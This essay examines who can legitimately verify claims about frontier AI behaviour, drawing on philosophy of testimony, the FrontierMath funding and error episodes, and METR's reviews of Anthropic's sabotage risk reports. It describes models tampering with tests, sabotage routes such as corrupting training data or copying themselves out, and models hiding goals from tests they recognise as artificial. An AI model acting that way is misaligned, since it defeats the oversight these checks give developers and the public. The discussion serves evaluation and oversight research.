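# Who counts as a legitimate verifier of frontier AI behaviour

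## What it takes to verify a model's behaviour

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The few companies that train them, called developers, also hold most of the evidence about how the models behave, including training records, internal test results and logs of use by their own staff. Verifying a model's behaviour means checking a stated claim about it against evidence. The check is useful to the public only if other people can reasonably rely on whoever did it. Non-profit testing organisations, government institutes, commercial auditors, academic experts and some AI models all do this kind of work.

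When a developer says its model does not do some particular thing, customers, insurers and legislators want to know whether that is true, but almost none of them can check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal with more than forty contributors, points out that public information rarely shows under what conditions a test ran, whether its result carries over to other settings, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. More openness would help only partly, because some details are properly confidential (a full description of a safeguard also shows how to break it) and many of the others mean little to non-specialists. Several of the contributors work for organisations that are paid to test models, so they have an interest in recommending more testing, but the gap they describe in public information does not depend on that recommendation.

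### Evaluation, verification, audit, certification

These words often stand in for one another, and a single claim shows how far apart they are. Suppose a developer says that its model, when it writes software, does not tamper with the tests that its code has to pass. (There are two ways to make a failing program pass a test: repair the program, or rewrite the test.)

An evaluation measures a model's behaviour, whether or not anyone has made a claim about it. For example, a tester might give the model 1,000 programming tasks and count how often it tampers with the tests. Even a count of zero would not comfortably rule out a tampering rate of 0.3%, because a model with that rate has about a one in twenty chance of completing all 1,000 tasks without tampering. Over a million tasks, the same rate would mean about 3,000 cases.

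Verification starts with the developer's claim. If the claim is that a model "does not" do something, the verifier has to establish whether that means never or less often than some stated rate, and which version of the model it covers, with which tools and under whose instructions. The verifier then has to look for evidence that could show the claim to be false. That evidence may well be in the company's own logs, where the tasks are longer and messier than a tester's. Brundage and colleagues define verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, but their definition does not specify who does the confirming. If a developer confirms its own claim to its own satisfaction, outsiders are no better informed, so verification in the sense that matters here needs a checker others can rely on.

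An audit covers the organisation as well as the model. The auditor of the tampering claim would ask who designed the tests, whether engineers had reported tampering that the published account left out, what the company has promised to do if the rate of tampering rises, and whether it keeps such promises. An audit may therefore include both evaluation and verification. The auditor may find that a claim is true even though the company reached it through a poor process.

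In certification, the strongest form of verification, a certifier attests that the model meets a fixed standard, and a buyer can act on the certificate without reading anything else. For the tampering claim, this would take an agreed test, an agreed threshold and a rule about when the certificate lapses, since developers alter their models continually and a sound conclusion can become misleading within weeks. The UK AI Security Institute judged in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that the science was too young for evaluations to support confident assurances that a system is safe. That paper dates from before the institute took its present name in February 2025, which makes it old by the standards of the field. But in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues, who grade audits by the assurance they give, thought the grade at which an auditor could rule out serious deception by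 the company was not yet feasible.

### Accuracy and entitlement

People who call a verifier legitimate may mean that it is likely to be right. Or they may mean that it is entitled to be relied on because it was appointed fairly, it is accountable for its mistakes, and the people affected by its findings can challenge them.

A verifier can easily have legitimacy without the ability to assess a model's behaviour, or the ability without the legitimacy. An anonymous employee might post internal logs in which the model repeatedly rewrites tests. The logs may be the best evidence anyone has, and the employee may be entirely right, but nobody chose this person, nobody can question them, and they will never have to correct an error. A statutory inspectorate, on the other hand, might have a published mandate and an appeals procedure but no staff who can follow a transcript (the full record of what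 a model wrote and did during a task). Its findings would be worth little despite its excellent standing.

Independence affects both whether a verifier's findings are accurate and whether it is entitled to judge, so it is the property that most tempts people to confuse the two questions. The AI Security Institute writes that outside evaluators often have legitimacy through their independence and lack of conflicts of interest, including in the choice of which risks to test for. Independence helps accuracy because an evaluator with no stake in the result is less likely to distort it. It also matters for entitlement, because it is unfair for a company to pick the judge in its own case, even an honest one. Other safeguards mostly serve one of these purposes. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors in an audit, without influence over its conclusions.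 That may improve accuracy a little, but it mainly strengthens the auditor's standing to judge, since a company can dismiss a finding it had no chance to answer.

### Believing what one cannot check

The question of whether an outsider can rationally believe a verifier predates AI. Hardwig (1985) begins *Epistemic Dependence* with a list of things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. Philosophers had usually held that a good reason to believe something is evidence of its truth, but by that standard most of what an educated person believes is not rational.

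Hardwig argues that a layperson who has no evidence for a proposition can still believe it rationally if she has good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons to believe it. This holds even if she could not do the inquiry herself and cannot judge, or perhaps even understand, the expert's evidence. Otherwise, we would have to say that people's beliefs become less rational as their culture's knowledge grows, because a complex culture has far more knowledge than any one member could check. Experts rely on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how a given number in it came about.

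A layperson's reasons for trusting an expert are reasons to think that the expert knows the subject, and they add nothing to the evidence for the expert's claim. A chain of such trust therefore has to end with someone who has the evidence. For example, a newspaper reader may believe a legislator, who believes an outside reviewer, who says that the model does not tamper with tests. The chain ends with the reviewer if the reviewer read the transcripts. A reviewer who read only the developer's summary of them is relying on the developer, so the reader has one source even if she thought she had two.

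Hardwig allows a layperson to refuse to defer to an expert who has an interest in the outcome, is lying or hiding a mistake, is covering for colleagues, or is giving way to social pressure. He adds that these suspicions matter more for laypeople than among peers, because peers can test an argument on its merits and will catch a colleague who cheats. That reassurance is much weaker for frontier models, because the people who could judge the evidence mostly cannot access it. When only the developer can inspect a model, even a professor of computer science is for many purposes a layperson about its behaviour. The developer knows the most about the model but also has an interest in the outcome, so by Hardwig's criteria a reader can decline to take the company's word without claiming to know better.

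Hardwig returned to the subject in a 1991 paper and put more weight on character. In *Believing on Trust*, Kappel (2014) summarises that paper's view that a trustworthy source reports her beliefs truthfully, competently and conscientiously, and that a scientific community has no alternative to trusting its members in this way. Hardwig did not think fear of punishment could replace this trust. According to Miller and Freiman, in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, he argued that sanctions for fraud in science are often absent or ineffective.

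Not everyone accepts that trust has to carry so much. Miller and Freiman describe a group of critics (Jonathan Adler, Elizabeth Fricker and Alvin Goldman) who reply that a hearer normally has plenty of indirect evidence: several sources confirm the same report, the speaker seems sincere and qualified, experts in the field have a record of correct predictions. Miller's answer is that a scientist with defective evidence and a scientist with sufficient evidence can look identical from the hearer's side, so what justifies the belief must lie partly with the speaker. Both points hold for AI, I think it is fair to say of the literature, but the critics' indirect evidence is unusually thin there. Few outsiders get the access they would need to repeat a test, and the facts that would settle whether a verifier was right may never come out. (Choosing between experts who disagree is a further problem,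 which the case of FrontierMath raises.)

Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, distinguishes trusting a source from relying on it. Trusting a source means assuming that it has good reasons for what it asserts, while relying on it means assuming only that it can have good reasons and is trying to. A baseball manager, for example, relies on a batter who misses more often than he hits. Reliance is justified when it rests on genuine indicators of competence and intention, and it yields a weaker belief, that what the source says might be true. Machery is writing about scientists' dealings with one another and sets the lay public aside, but his distinction also suits the reader of a safety report, who doesn't need to decide whether the verifier is a person of good character. She can look for indicators of the verifier's competence and intention and adjust her confidence accordingly.

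None of this establishes who is entitled to verify a model's behaviour. *An Ecology of Epistemic Authority* (2012) contrasts trust among scientists with knowledge that an unaccountable institution imposes from above, and argues that Hardwig's account is a weaker model for democratic practice than many philosophers have assumed. A layperson may have good reason to believe an evaluator is correct and still object that she had no say in who the evaluator is or what it looks for.

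### Competence, independence, access, freedom to report

The 1991 paper also breaks down what a hearer has to believe, in a scheme that Kappel sets out. The hearer knows what the source says. She believes that the source is speaking truthfully, that it is in a position to know what would count as good reasons and to have them, and that it does have them when it thinks it does. This gives four conditions for a verifier: competence, access, independence and freedom to report. Competence is knowing what would count as good evidence and judging correctly whether one has it. Access is having the evidence. Independence is the best visible sign of truthfulness, which is hard to observe from outside. Freedom to report is needed because, if a company can shape a report before publication, the hearer may not know what the verifier actually says.

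A verifier who lacks competence can mislead readers without meaning to. A tester who sets only easy tasks will see no tampering with the tests, because a model that can solve the problem has no reason to cheat. Testers also need skill at elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do through better prompts, extra tools, further training or the removal of safeguards. The AI Security Institute admitted that it had a long way to go before it could claim to reach a model's ceiling, so a low score may reflect the tester's limits rather than the model's. Incompetent testers can also raise false alarms by reporting tampering when the test was wrong and the model was right to change it.

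A report by an evaluator who isn't independent can mislead even if every sentence in it is true, because the evaluator may choose what to examine with the result in mind. An evaluator who hopes for the next contract can test the model where it is likely to do well, or stop when the results look good. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar pressure inside companies, where safety teams may have to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date. For outside auditors, they recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for staff who move between the industry and its auditors.

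A verifier without access can test only the product that the public can buy, while the claim may concern a version that only employees use, or one with fewer restrictions that only certain customers receive. Its findings may therefore be correct but about the wrong version. Access ranges from a public interface to a desk inside the company, and a verifier must also use the access it has. Machery discusses a senior scientist who had the competence and the right to review a junior colleague's original data. She recalled that she stopped doing so after his exciting early results, and the data turned out to be fabricated.

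Readers cannot tell when a verifier lacks the freedom to report, though the verifier itself knows. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information, usually under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. A verifier can be free to report without publishing everything. The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from an international group of government AI institutes, advises evaluators to withhold dangerous data, methods of attack and test questions that would leak into later training. It also asks them to state the purpose, the method, the exact model version, the uncertainty and any conflict of interest. The important distinction is whether redaction (the removal of text or data before publication) changes what a reader would conclude.

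These conditions tend to conflict. The developer's own staff have the most access and the least independence, while outsiders who can speak freely often have too little access to learn much. A verifier usually needs the developer's permission to get access, and the developer can attach terms to that permission.

The scheme does not require the source to be human. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) extends Hardwig's idea of dependence to AI agents that supply people with knowledge, and argues that these agents should show competence, openness to being proved wrong, and good epistemic conduct. It is less obvious what independence could mean for a program that a developer trained.

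### What a clean report is worth

A clean report is a published statement that a verifier found no serious fault. Basic probability gives a usable estimate of how much such a report should reassure anyone, and shows where the conditions above affect that estimate.

Let *s* be the test's sensitivity, the share of real faults that it flags. Let *f* be its false-alarm rate, the share of sound models that it flags by mistake (one minus its specificity, the share of sound models that it passes). Let *q* be the probability that someone suppresses a bad finding about a faulty model, so that a clean report appears instead. If the model is faulty, a bad report reaches the public only when the test catches the fault and nobody suppresses the result, which happens with probability *s*(1 − *q*). In every other case the report is clean:

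$$P(\text{clean} \mid \text{faulty}) = 1 - s(1-q)$$

If the model is sound, and assuming that false alarms do get published, then

$$P(\text{clean} \mid \text{sound}) = 1 - f$$

Write *p* for the probability of a fault before anyone has seen the report. Bayes' rule gives the probability afterwards:

$$P(\text{faulty} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{p\,[1 - s(1-q)]}{p\,[1 - s(1-q)] + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

In an illustrative case that describes no actual verifier, 20% of models are faulty (*p* = 20%), and the test flags 70% of faulty models (*s* = 0.7) and 5% of sound ones (*f* = 0.05). Out of 1,000 models, the test flags 140 of the 200 faulty ones and misses 60, and it passes 760 of the 800 sound ones. With no suppression, 60 of the 820 clean reports concern faulty models, so a clean report lowers the probability of a fault from 20% to about 7%. If 30% of the 140 correct findings of fault are suppressed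 (*q* = 0.3), another 42 faulty models receive clean reports. Faulty models then account for 102 of the 862 clean reports, or about 12%. The laboratory work is the same in both cases, but suppression makes the reduction in probability from a clean report just over a third smaller.

Other values of *s* and *q*, with the same prior and false-alarm rate, give the following chances that a model with a clean report is faulty.

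| Sensitivity *s* | *q* = 0 | *q* = 0.3 | *q* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.6% | 14.6% | 17.4% |
| 0.7 | 7.3% | 11.8% | 15.9% |
| 0.9 | 2.6% | 8.9% | 14.4% |

Sensitivity and suppression enter the formula only through the product *s*(1 − *q*), so a weakness in either can cancel an improvement in the other. A perfect test whose bad findings are suppressed 30% of the time is exactly as useful to the reader as a test that misses 30% of faults but has all its findings published. An evaluator's competence and access mostly affect *s*, and its freedom to report affects *q*. Independence affects both, since an evaluator with a stake in the result may choose a gentler test and may also keep quiet about what it finds. A developer that pays for better tests but keeps control over publication improves only *s*, which it was already willing to improve.

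Suppression weakens a report of a fault much less than it weakens a clean report. With the same numbers, a published finding of a fault raises the 20% probability of a fault to about 78% without suppression and to 71% with *q* = 0.3. The false-alarm rate limits how strong this evidence can be, but it hardly matters for a clean report. How to balance missed faults against false alarms is partly a question of values, and a reader who relies on a verifier accepts the verifier's choice, usually without knowing what it was.

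With no suppression, a second clean report lowers the probability from 7% to about 2% if its errors are independent of the first report's. But two evaluators who use the same restricted interface and similar tasks will tend to miss the same faults, and in the worst case the probability stays at 7%.

A company that can suppress a true finding can presumably suppress a false alarm too, but dropping the assumption that it doesn't lowers the 12% figure by less than two tenths of a percentage point. It matters much more whether a clean report replaces the suppressed one, as in the formula. If the company publishes nothing instead, the chance of a fault after a clean report stays at 7%, and the missing report itself becomes evidence of a fault. Suppose the company suppresses 30% of all bad findings, true or false. Of the 1,000 models, 42 faulty ones and 12 sound ones then have no report, so a reader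 who knows that a model was tested but never sees the result should put the chance of a fault at about 78%. A reader who never knew about the test learns nothing from the missing report, which is a reason for verifiers to announce their tests before they run them.

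## Expert communities as verifiers, in the case of FrontierMath

Estimating how many faults a test misses requires knowing some of the right answers. Only specialists know them for a frontier model's hardest work, so outsiders have to decide whether to believe the specialists. That decision should be easiest in mathematics, because a well-posed problem has one answer and mathematicians rarely disagree about it for long. FrontierMath is a test of several hundred mathematics problems, nearly all unpublished, that the research organisation Epoch AI built to measure how well AI models reason. It measures ability rather than conduct, so it cannot show whether a model tampers with tests. But twice between January 2025 and June 2026, outsiders learned that they had less reason to rely on its scores than they had thought, and the reasons for doubt would also apply to expert judgement of almost anything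 a model does.

### How the problems were written, reviewed and scored

More than 70 mathematicians worked on FrontierMath, according to *Thinking Machines* (2025), an overview of mathematical reasoning in language models. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to problems suited to advanced graduate students, and Tier 4 is research-level. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days.

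The original FrontierMath paper, by Glazer, Erdil, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), required each submitted problem to be new, because a model may have seen any published one in training. A program had to be able to check the answer, and the chance of guessing it without doing most of the mathematics had to be less than about 1%. Another mathematician then reviewed the problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty. Epoch sent a random subsample to second reviewers, and when it announced the test in November 2024, it reported that about 1 problem in 20 had needed correction.

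Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes how models are scored. The model can reason at length and run Python code, up to a hard limit of a million tokens (the fragments of words in which models read and write). It then submits a short program that returns its answer, and gets one point if the answer is right and none otherwise. Nobody grades the reasoning, which keeps the marking fast and avoids subjective judgment, but the score then depends entirely on the answer key and doesn't show how the model reached its answer. For example, Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that when models solved two problems by the combinatorialist Jay Pantone, he judged the solutions valid but noted that both used numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended.

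Scores also depend on the tester's set-up. In the discussion of *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a reader complained that OpenAI reported 32% for o3-mini while Epoch reported 11%. Differences in tools and computing time can produce such a gap without anyone misreporting, but an outsider who wants one number has to choose whom to believe.

### OpenAI's money and OpenAI's access

Epoch announced FrontierMath without naming its sponsor. In December 2024, when OpenAI announced its o3 model with a record score on the test, Epoch updated its paper to disclose OpenAI's support but did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them. The LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* then complained that most people, and most of the contributors, had believed that the questions and answers would stay fully private and that only Epoch would run the test. The post's author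 also believed that some of the paper's named authors had not known about the funding.

Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had the statements and solutions, except for a set of 50 problems still in preparation, for which it would receive only the statements. Epoch could test any developer's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It asked for that permission before the November announcement and received it only ahead of o3's launch. The contract did not stop Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying for their work, but many of them did not know. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said they should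 have pushed harder for openness about the partnership from the start. He also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the material.

FrontierMath fell short on independence, because OpenAI paid for the test and was one of the companies under test. It also fell short on freedom to report, because Epoch could publish every score but not disclose the funding, which readers most needed to know about to interpret the scores. The mathematicians' competence was not in dispute. No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained on the problems, but outsiders cannot check its verbal promise not to do so. When Epoch published its clarification, it was still finalising the held-out set that might have provided a check.

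Later results give some reassurance. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares the OpenAI model's scores on problems whose solutions OpenAI had with its scores on problems Epoch held out. On Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the held-out ones, a gap in the direction one would expect if access had helped. On Tier 4, the gap ran the other way, at 25% and 55%. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. However, this check is weak because the lower tiers had only 53 held-out problems, so the gap there would have had to reach about 15 percentage points to be significant.

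Epoch controlled access more carefully when it tested a Google system. According to *AI co-mathematician* (2026), Epoch's staff entered the Tier 4 problems and collected the answers themselves, and the developers saw neither the problems nor the answers. The system solved 23 of 48 problems.

### The correction of June 2026

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI said in a notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were right and promised new scores after a thorough human review. It released the corrected version on 12 June, having repaired 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. The share was only slightly lower among the research-level problems in Tier 4, where Epoch repaired or removed 19 of 50.

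That is about eight times the error rate Epoch reported from its second reviews in 2024. A plausible reason is that the only sure way to check an answer is to solve the problem, which takes hours or days, and that a reviewer who reads the author's solution and finds it convincing will write much the same report as one who solved it from scratch.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical. After the correction, models ranked in much the same order but all scored higher, as one would expect when correct answers had been marked wrong. If none of the faulty problems could have earned a point, even a perfect solver would have scored only about 58%. GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 50% on the uncorrected Tiers 1 to 3, and some readers must have taken this to mean that half of the problems were still beyond it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the corrected test with 87%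 on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. It is a newer model, so the rise from 50% reflects both a better model and a corrected answer key. The errors had little effect on comparisons between models, but claims about what AI could not do were partly based on mathematicians' mistakes.

Epoch deserves credit for looking for the errors, publishing the error rate and leaving the old version available. But specialists had approved these problems, and the flaws were found only when AI models were used to help check them, which weakens the case for expert review in general.

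### What a novice can go on

A layperson can be justified in relying on an expert whose evidence she cannot judge, as Hardwig argued, but his account gives her little help when experts disagree. Alvin Goldman takes up that problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) and lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use: the arguments the experts give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

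Arguments are hard for a novice to use because she cannot test the premises. Goldman thinks she may still notice that only one side has answers to the other's objections. In the funding dispute, critics said that OpenAI's access had spoilt the scores, and Epoch replied with a held-out set and later with results on it. A reader can follow that exchange without knowing any number theory. Goldman admits that people can mistake fluency for being right. Fluency probably counts for more in this field than in most, because people argue about new AI models in blog posts and on social media within hours of a release.

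The agreement of other experts seems like the obvious thing to look for, and Goldman's analysis shows when it is worth something. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and an expert endorses it with probability 80% if it is true and 20% if it is false. Her endorsement raises its probability to 80%. Now suppose a second expert repeats whatever she says with probability *c*, and otherwise judges for himself just as reliably as she does. His endorsement multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by

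$$\frac{c + 0.8(1-c)}{c + 0.2(1-c)}$$

If he always judges for himself (*c* = 0), this factor is 4 and the probability rises to 94%. If he copies her half the time, the factor is 1.5 and the probability rises only to 86%. If he always copies her, the factor is 1 and his endorsement adds nothing. Goldman's example is a guru with slavish followers, whose agreement adds no evidence however many there are. Goldman requires only that the second expert be more likely to agree with the first when she is right than when she is wrong, so the second expert need not be completely independent.

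A FrontierMath reviewer's agreement with an author was probably only partly independent, because a reviewer who can see the solution tends to repeat the author's mistakes. An AI model may be a useful extra reviewer because it makes different mistakes. Human evaluators who share software, test questions and former employers are more likely to make the same mistakes as one another.

Credentials summarise what other qualified people think of an expert. The mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath's problems had excellent credentials in mathematics, but a professorship in number theory doesn't certify that its holder can write a test for an AI system. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002). Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field. Interactional expertise is the ability to discuss that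 work competently without being able to do it, and people acquire it by spending a long time with those who can. Collins had studied gravitational-wave physicists for decades, and in 2006 nine researchers compared his answers to technical questions with those of a real physicist. Seven could not tell which was which, and two took Collins for the physicist.

Evaluating a model's mathematics takes contributory expertise in both mathematics and AI testing. Few people have both, and no degree covers the combination. Interactional expertise is enough to ask who holds the answer key, the question that opened the funding dispute, but not to find a wrong answer in the key. Collins and Evans would listen only to people with relevant expertise, formally qualified or not, on the technical part of a public decision, and would leave the political part to everyone. Whether the answer to a FrontierMath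 problem is right is a technical question, but how much a given failure by an AI model should worry society is a political one, and an evaluator's skill gives her no special claim to settle it.

Interests and biases are the easiest evidence for a novice to use, because anyone can understand a financial tie. In AI evaluation, an evaluator who hopes for another contract from a developer has a reason to test gently, while one who entered the field out of fear of AI has a reason to see danger. A finding carries more weight when it goes against the interest of whoever reports it, so a clean report from a known alarmist is stronger evidence than the same report from the developer's contractor.

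Goldman thinks an expert's track record is the most useful evidence, because anyone may later be able to check claims that only experts could assess at first. A novice who cannot follow the calculation behind a predicted eclipse can still go outside on the day and see whether it happens.

### How forecasts of AI progress have fared

Forecasts of AI progress can be checked in a similar way. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, ran a tournament in which subject experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events) estimated the chances of many outcomes. In 2025 it published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which scored the predictions whose deadlines had passed.

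Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. On three standard tests of language models, the experts had given a 21% to 44% chance to the scores that models reached by mid-2025, and the superforecasters 7% to 20%. AI systems also performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across all subjects, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy on the short-term questions had no clear relation to how likely they thought human extinction was.

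Epoch itself misjudged how quickly AI would progress on FrontierMath. In a passage that *AI co-mathematician* quotes, Epoch wrote that some Tier 4 problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the tier, leaving about five of its 41 private problems unsolved.

Experts who forecast poorly may still be able to judge an existing model, just as a doctor who predicts epidemics badly may read X-rays well. But their forecasting record is a good reason to discount an expert who says that models will not be able to do something for years. A more relevant record for verification would compare an evaluator's past findings with what later proved true, and hardly any evaluator has one. FrontierMath's correction is valuable partly because someone went back and counted the errors.

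### The charge of a small circle

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, argues that people who work on AI safety form a single community with its own web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions. Its founding ideas come from effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources) and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. Ahmed and colleagues hold that the community's moral convictions and its claims to knowledge have fused, and that its members carry both into companies, universities and government. If that is right, agreement among safety evaluators has a high *c*. The evaluators may also all overlook some harms that deserve a test, and more testing of the same kind would not reveal the omission.

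Defenders can reply that every science trains its members in common assumptions, and that a shared worldview matters less when a finding is a count that a hostile critic could repeat. They can also point to FrontierMath, where a harsh complaint about Epoch's funding appeared on LessWrong, one of the community's own forums. They can argue that members of a community that protected its own would not have published the complaint there.

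The reply works better for findings than for the choice of what to test. An outsider with access to the same model can check whether it tampers with tests, regardless of the first evaluator's views about the distant future. But repeating the evaluation won't show that the evaluators should have been testing for something else. The reply also depends on critics having access, which they mostly lack for frontier models. An evaluator from a different background who examines the same evidence would therefore add more than another member of the circle.

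### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematics offers a way to check proofs without trusting a group of experts. An author can write a proof in the programming language Lean, and a computer then checks every step. If the proof passes, a reader who trusts the small checking program does not need to know who wrote the proof, who paid for it or what the author believes.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model, with results on 372 problems. Only about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised another fourteen. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of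 the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had a Lean proof, according to the blogger thezvi in *New Math from OpenAI*. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the error, but Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts.

Readers must rely on expert judgement for the unformalised majority, and that is slow. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts close to his speciality, found seven relevant and only one formally verified, and expected acceptance to take time, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Experts also have to decide what counts as correct. In June 2026, a jury of anonymous specialists graded four AI systems' answers to ten research-level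 problems, as Nature reported. The graders passed a proof if its flaws were minor and probably easy to repair. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes some answers that were borderline under this unclear standard.

thezvi thinks the October manuscripts must be mostly sound, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and few have. There is something in this, but how much depends on how many manuscripts anyone has read closely. The FrontierMath problems also looked sound for over a year. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology takes a middle position: he expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

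Lean proofs still need expert review, because the computer checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement expresses what the mathematician meant. If the mathematics is mistranslated into Lean, a valid proof can establish the wrong theorem. Some problems are also hard to state in Lean, which Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* gives as one reason its collection of open problems does not use it. Epoch has since built another test that does use Lean, with 68 unsolved problems associated with Paul Erdős.

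Checking the proofs also does not verify OpenAI's claims about its model. The company told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. A proof assistant cannot confirm this, because the same proof would pass even if mathematicians had spent a month steering the model towards it. OpenAI published neither the prompts nor the computing time for each problem, although its advisory group had recommended releasing such details, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Sutherland advised treating such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results.

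## METR's reports on Anthropic, written from evidence the public cannot see

Outsiders usually cannot read the evidence for a claim about a frontier model's behaviour, because it is in the developer's internal records. The first verifier is therefore nearly always the developer itself, which publishes its findings in two kinds of document. A system card accompanies a new model and describes the tests the company ran and the results. In a risk report, the company argues for a conclusion about how dangerous its models are, based on what they can do, how they tend to behave and what safeguards surround them.

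The developer's staff know how early versions behaved, what went into the training data and how good the unreleased models are, but the company also decides which of its findings to publish. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. The public wording was defensible, but readers couldn't tell from it how close the estimate was to two.

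METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, was the outside evaluator that read the private version of the report. It calculated from the figures there that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, though developers give it access to their models and free use of them. METR's *Updates* lists donors' commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. METR therefore has no fee to lose by annoying a developer, but it could lose the access it needs for its next review.

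### Reviewing the developer's own argument

METR's first review concerned sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic had listed nine ways this could happen, including a model hiding weaknesses in code, corrupting its successors' training data or copying itself outside the company. The company argued that the risk from its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It based this on three claims about Opus 4: the model was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

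According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal team that stress-tests such arguments, and sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that it expected its judgement to depend on. It then asked how the company had checked the accuracy of its monitoring, what had become of a "deceptive AI persona" seen in early versions of the model, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. Anthropic answered in writing and in interviews, but METR could not publish the answers to the checklist.

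METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might be pursuing unintended goals by a kind of instinct, without the written reasoning that Anthropic's tests would pick up. METR thought this unlikely in a model of such limited ability and lowered its confidence only slightly.

An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version lists 3 and 9, largely because Anthropic had fixed many of them. These fixes improved the risk report, but they also mean that METR endorsed an argument it had helped to correct. Publishing both counts lets readers see how much the argument changed.

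Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered their scope, whether Anthropic's stated reasons were sound, whether the redactions balanced the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether any hidden passage mattered to METR's disagreements with the report. It found that the redactions were small, marked in place and justified on balance. Most concerned how Anthropic trained its models and filtered the data. The only ones that mattered to METR's assessment concerned how much the models differed from earlier ones, and at METR's request Anthropic described in the public text the kind of information it had withheld. Readers of the review cannot see the hidden passages, but they have METR's word that the passages contain no reason to reject the conclusion.

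In March 2026, METR published a review of a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. The public version had five redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* again found that disclosure would have harmed Anthropic without telling the public much about the risk, though METR thought Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm. None of the redacted text had much influence on METR's conclusions.

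METR agreed once more that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but its reservations were more serious. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from the company's tests, and METR said it was "uncertain" about this. The model could probably recognise that many of the test scenarios were artificial, and METR knew of some mild misbehaviour that the tests had missed. The main evidence that the model's abilities were limited was a small survey of Anthropic's staff. METR added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, so its confidence came partly from evidence that was also available to the public.

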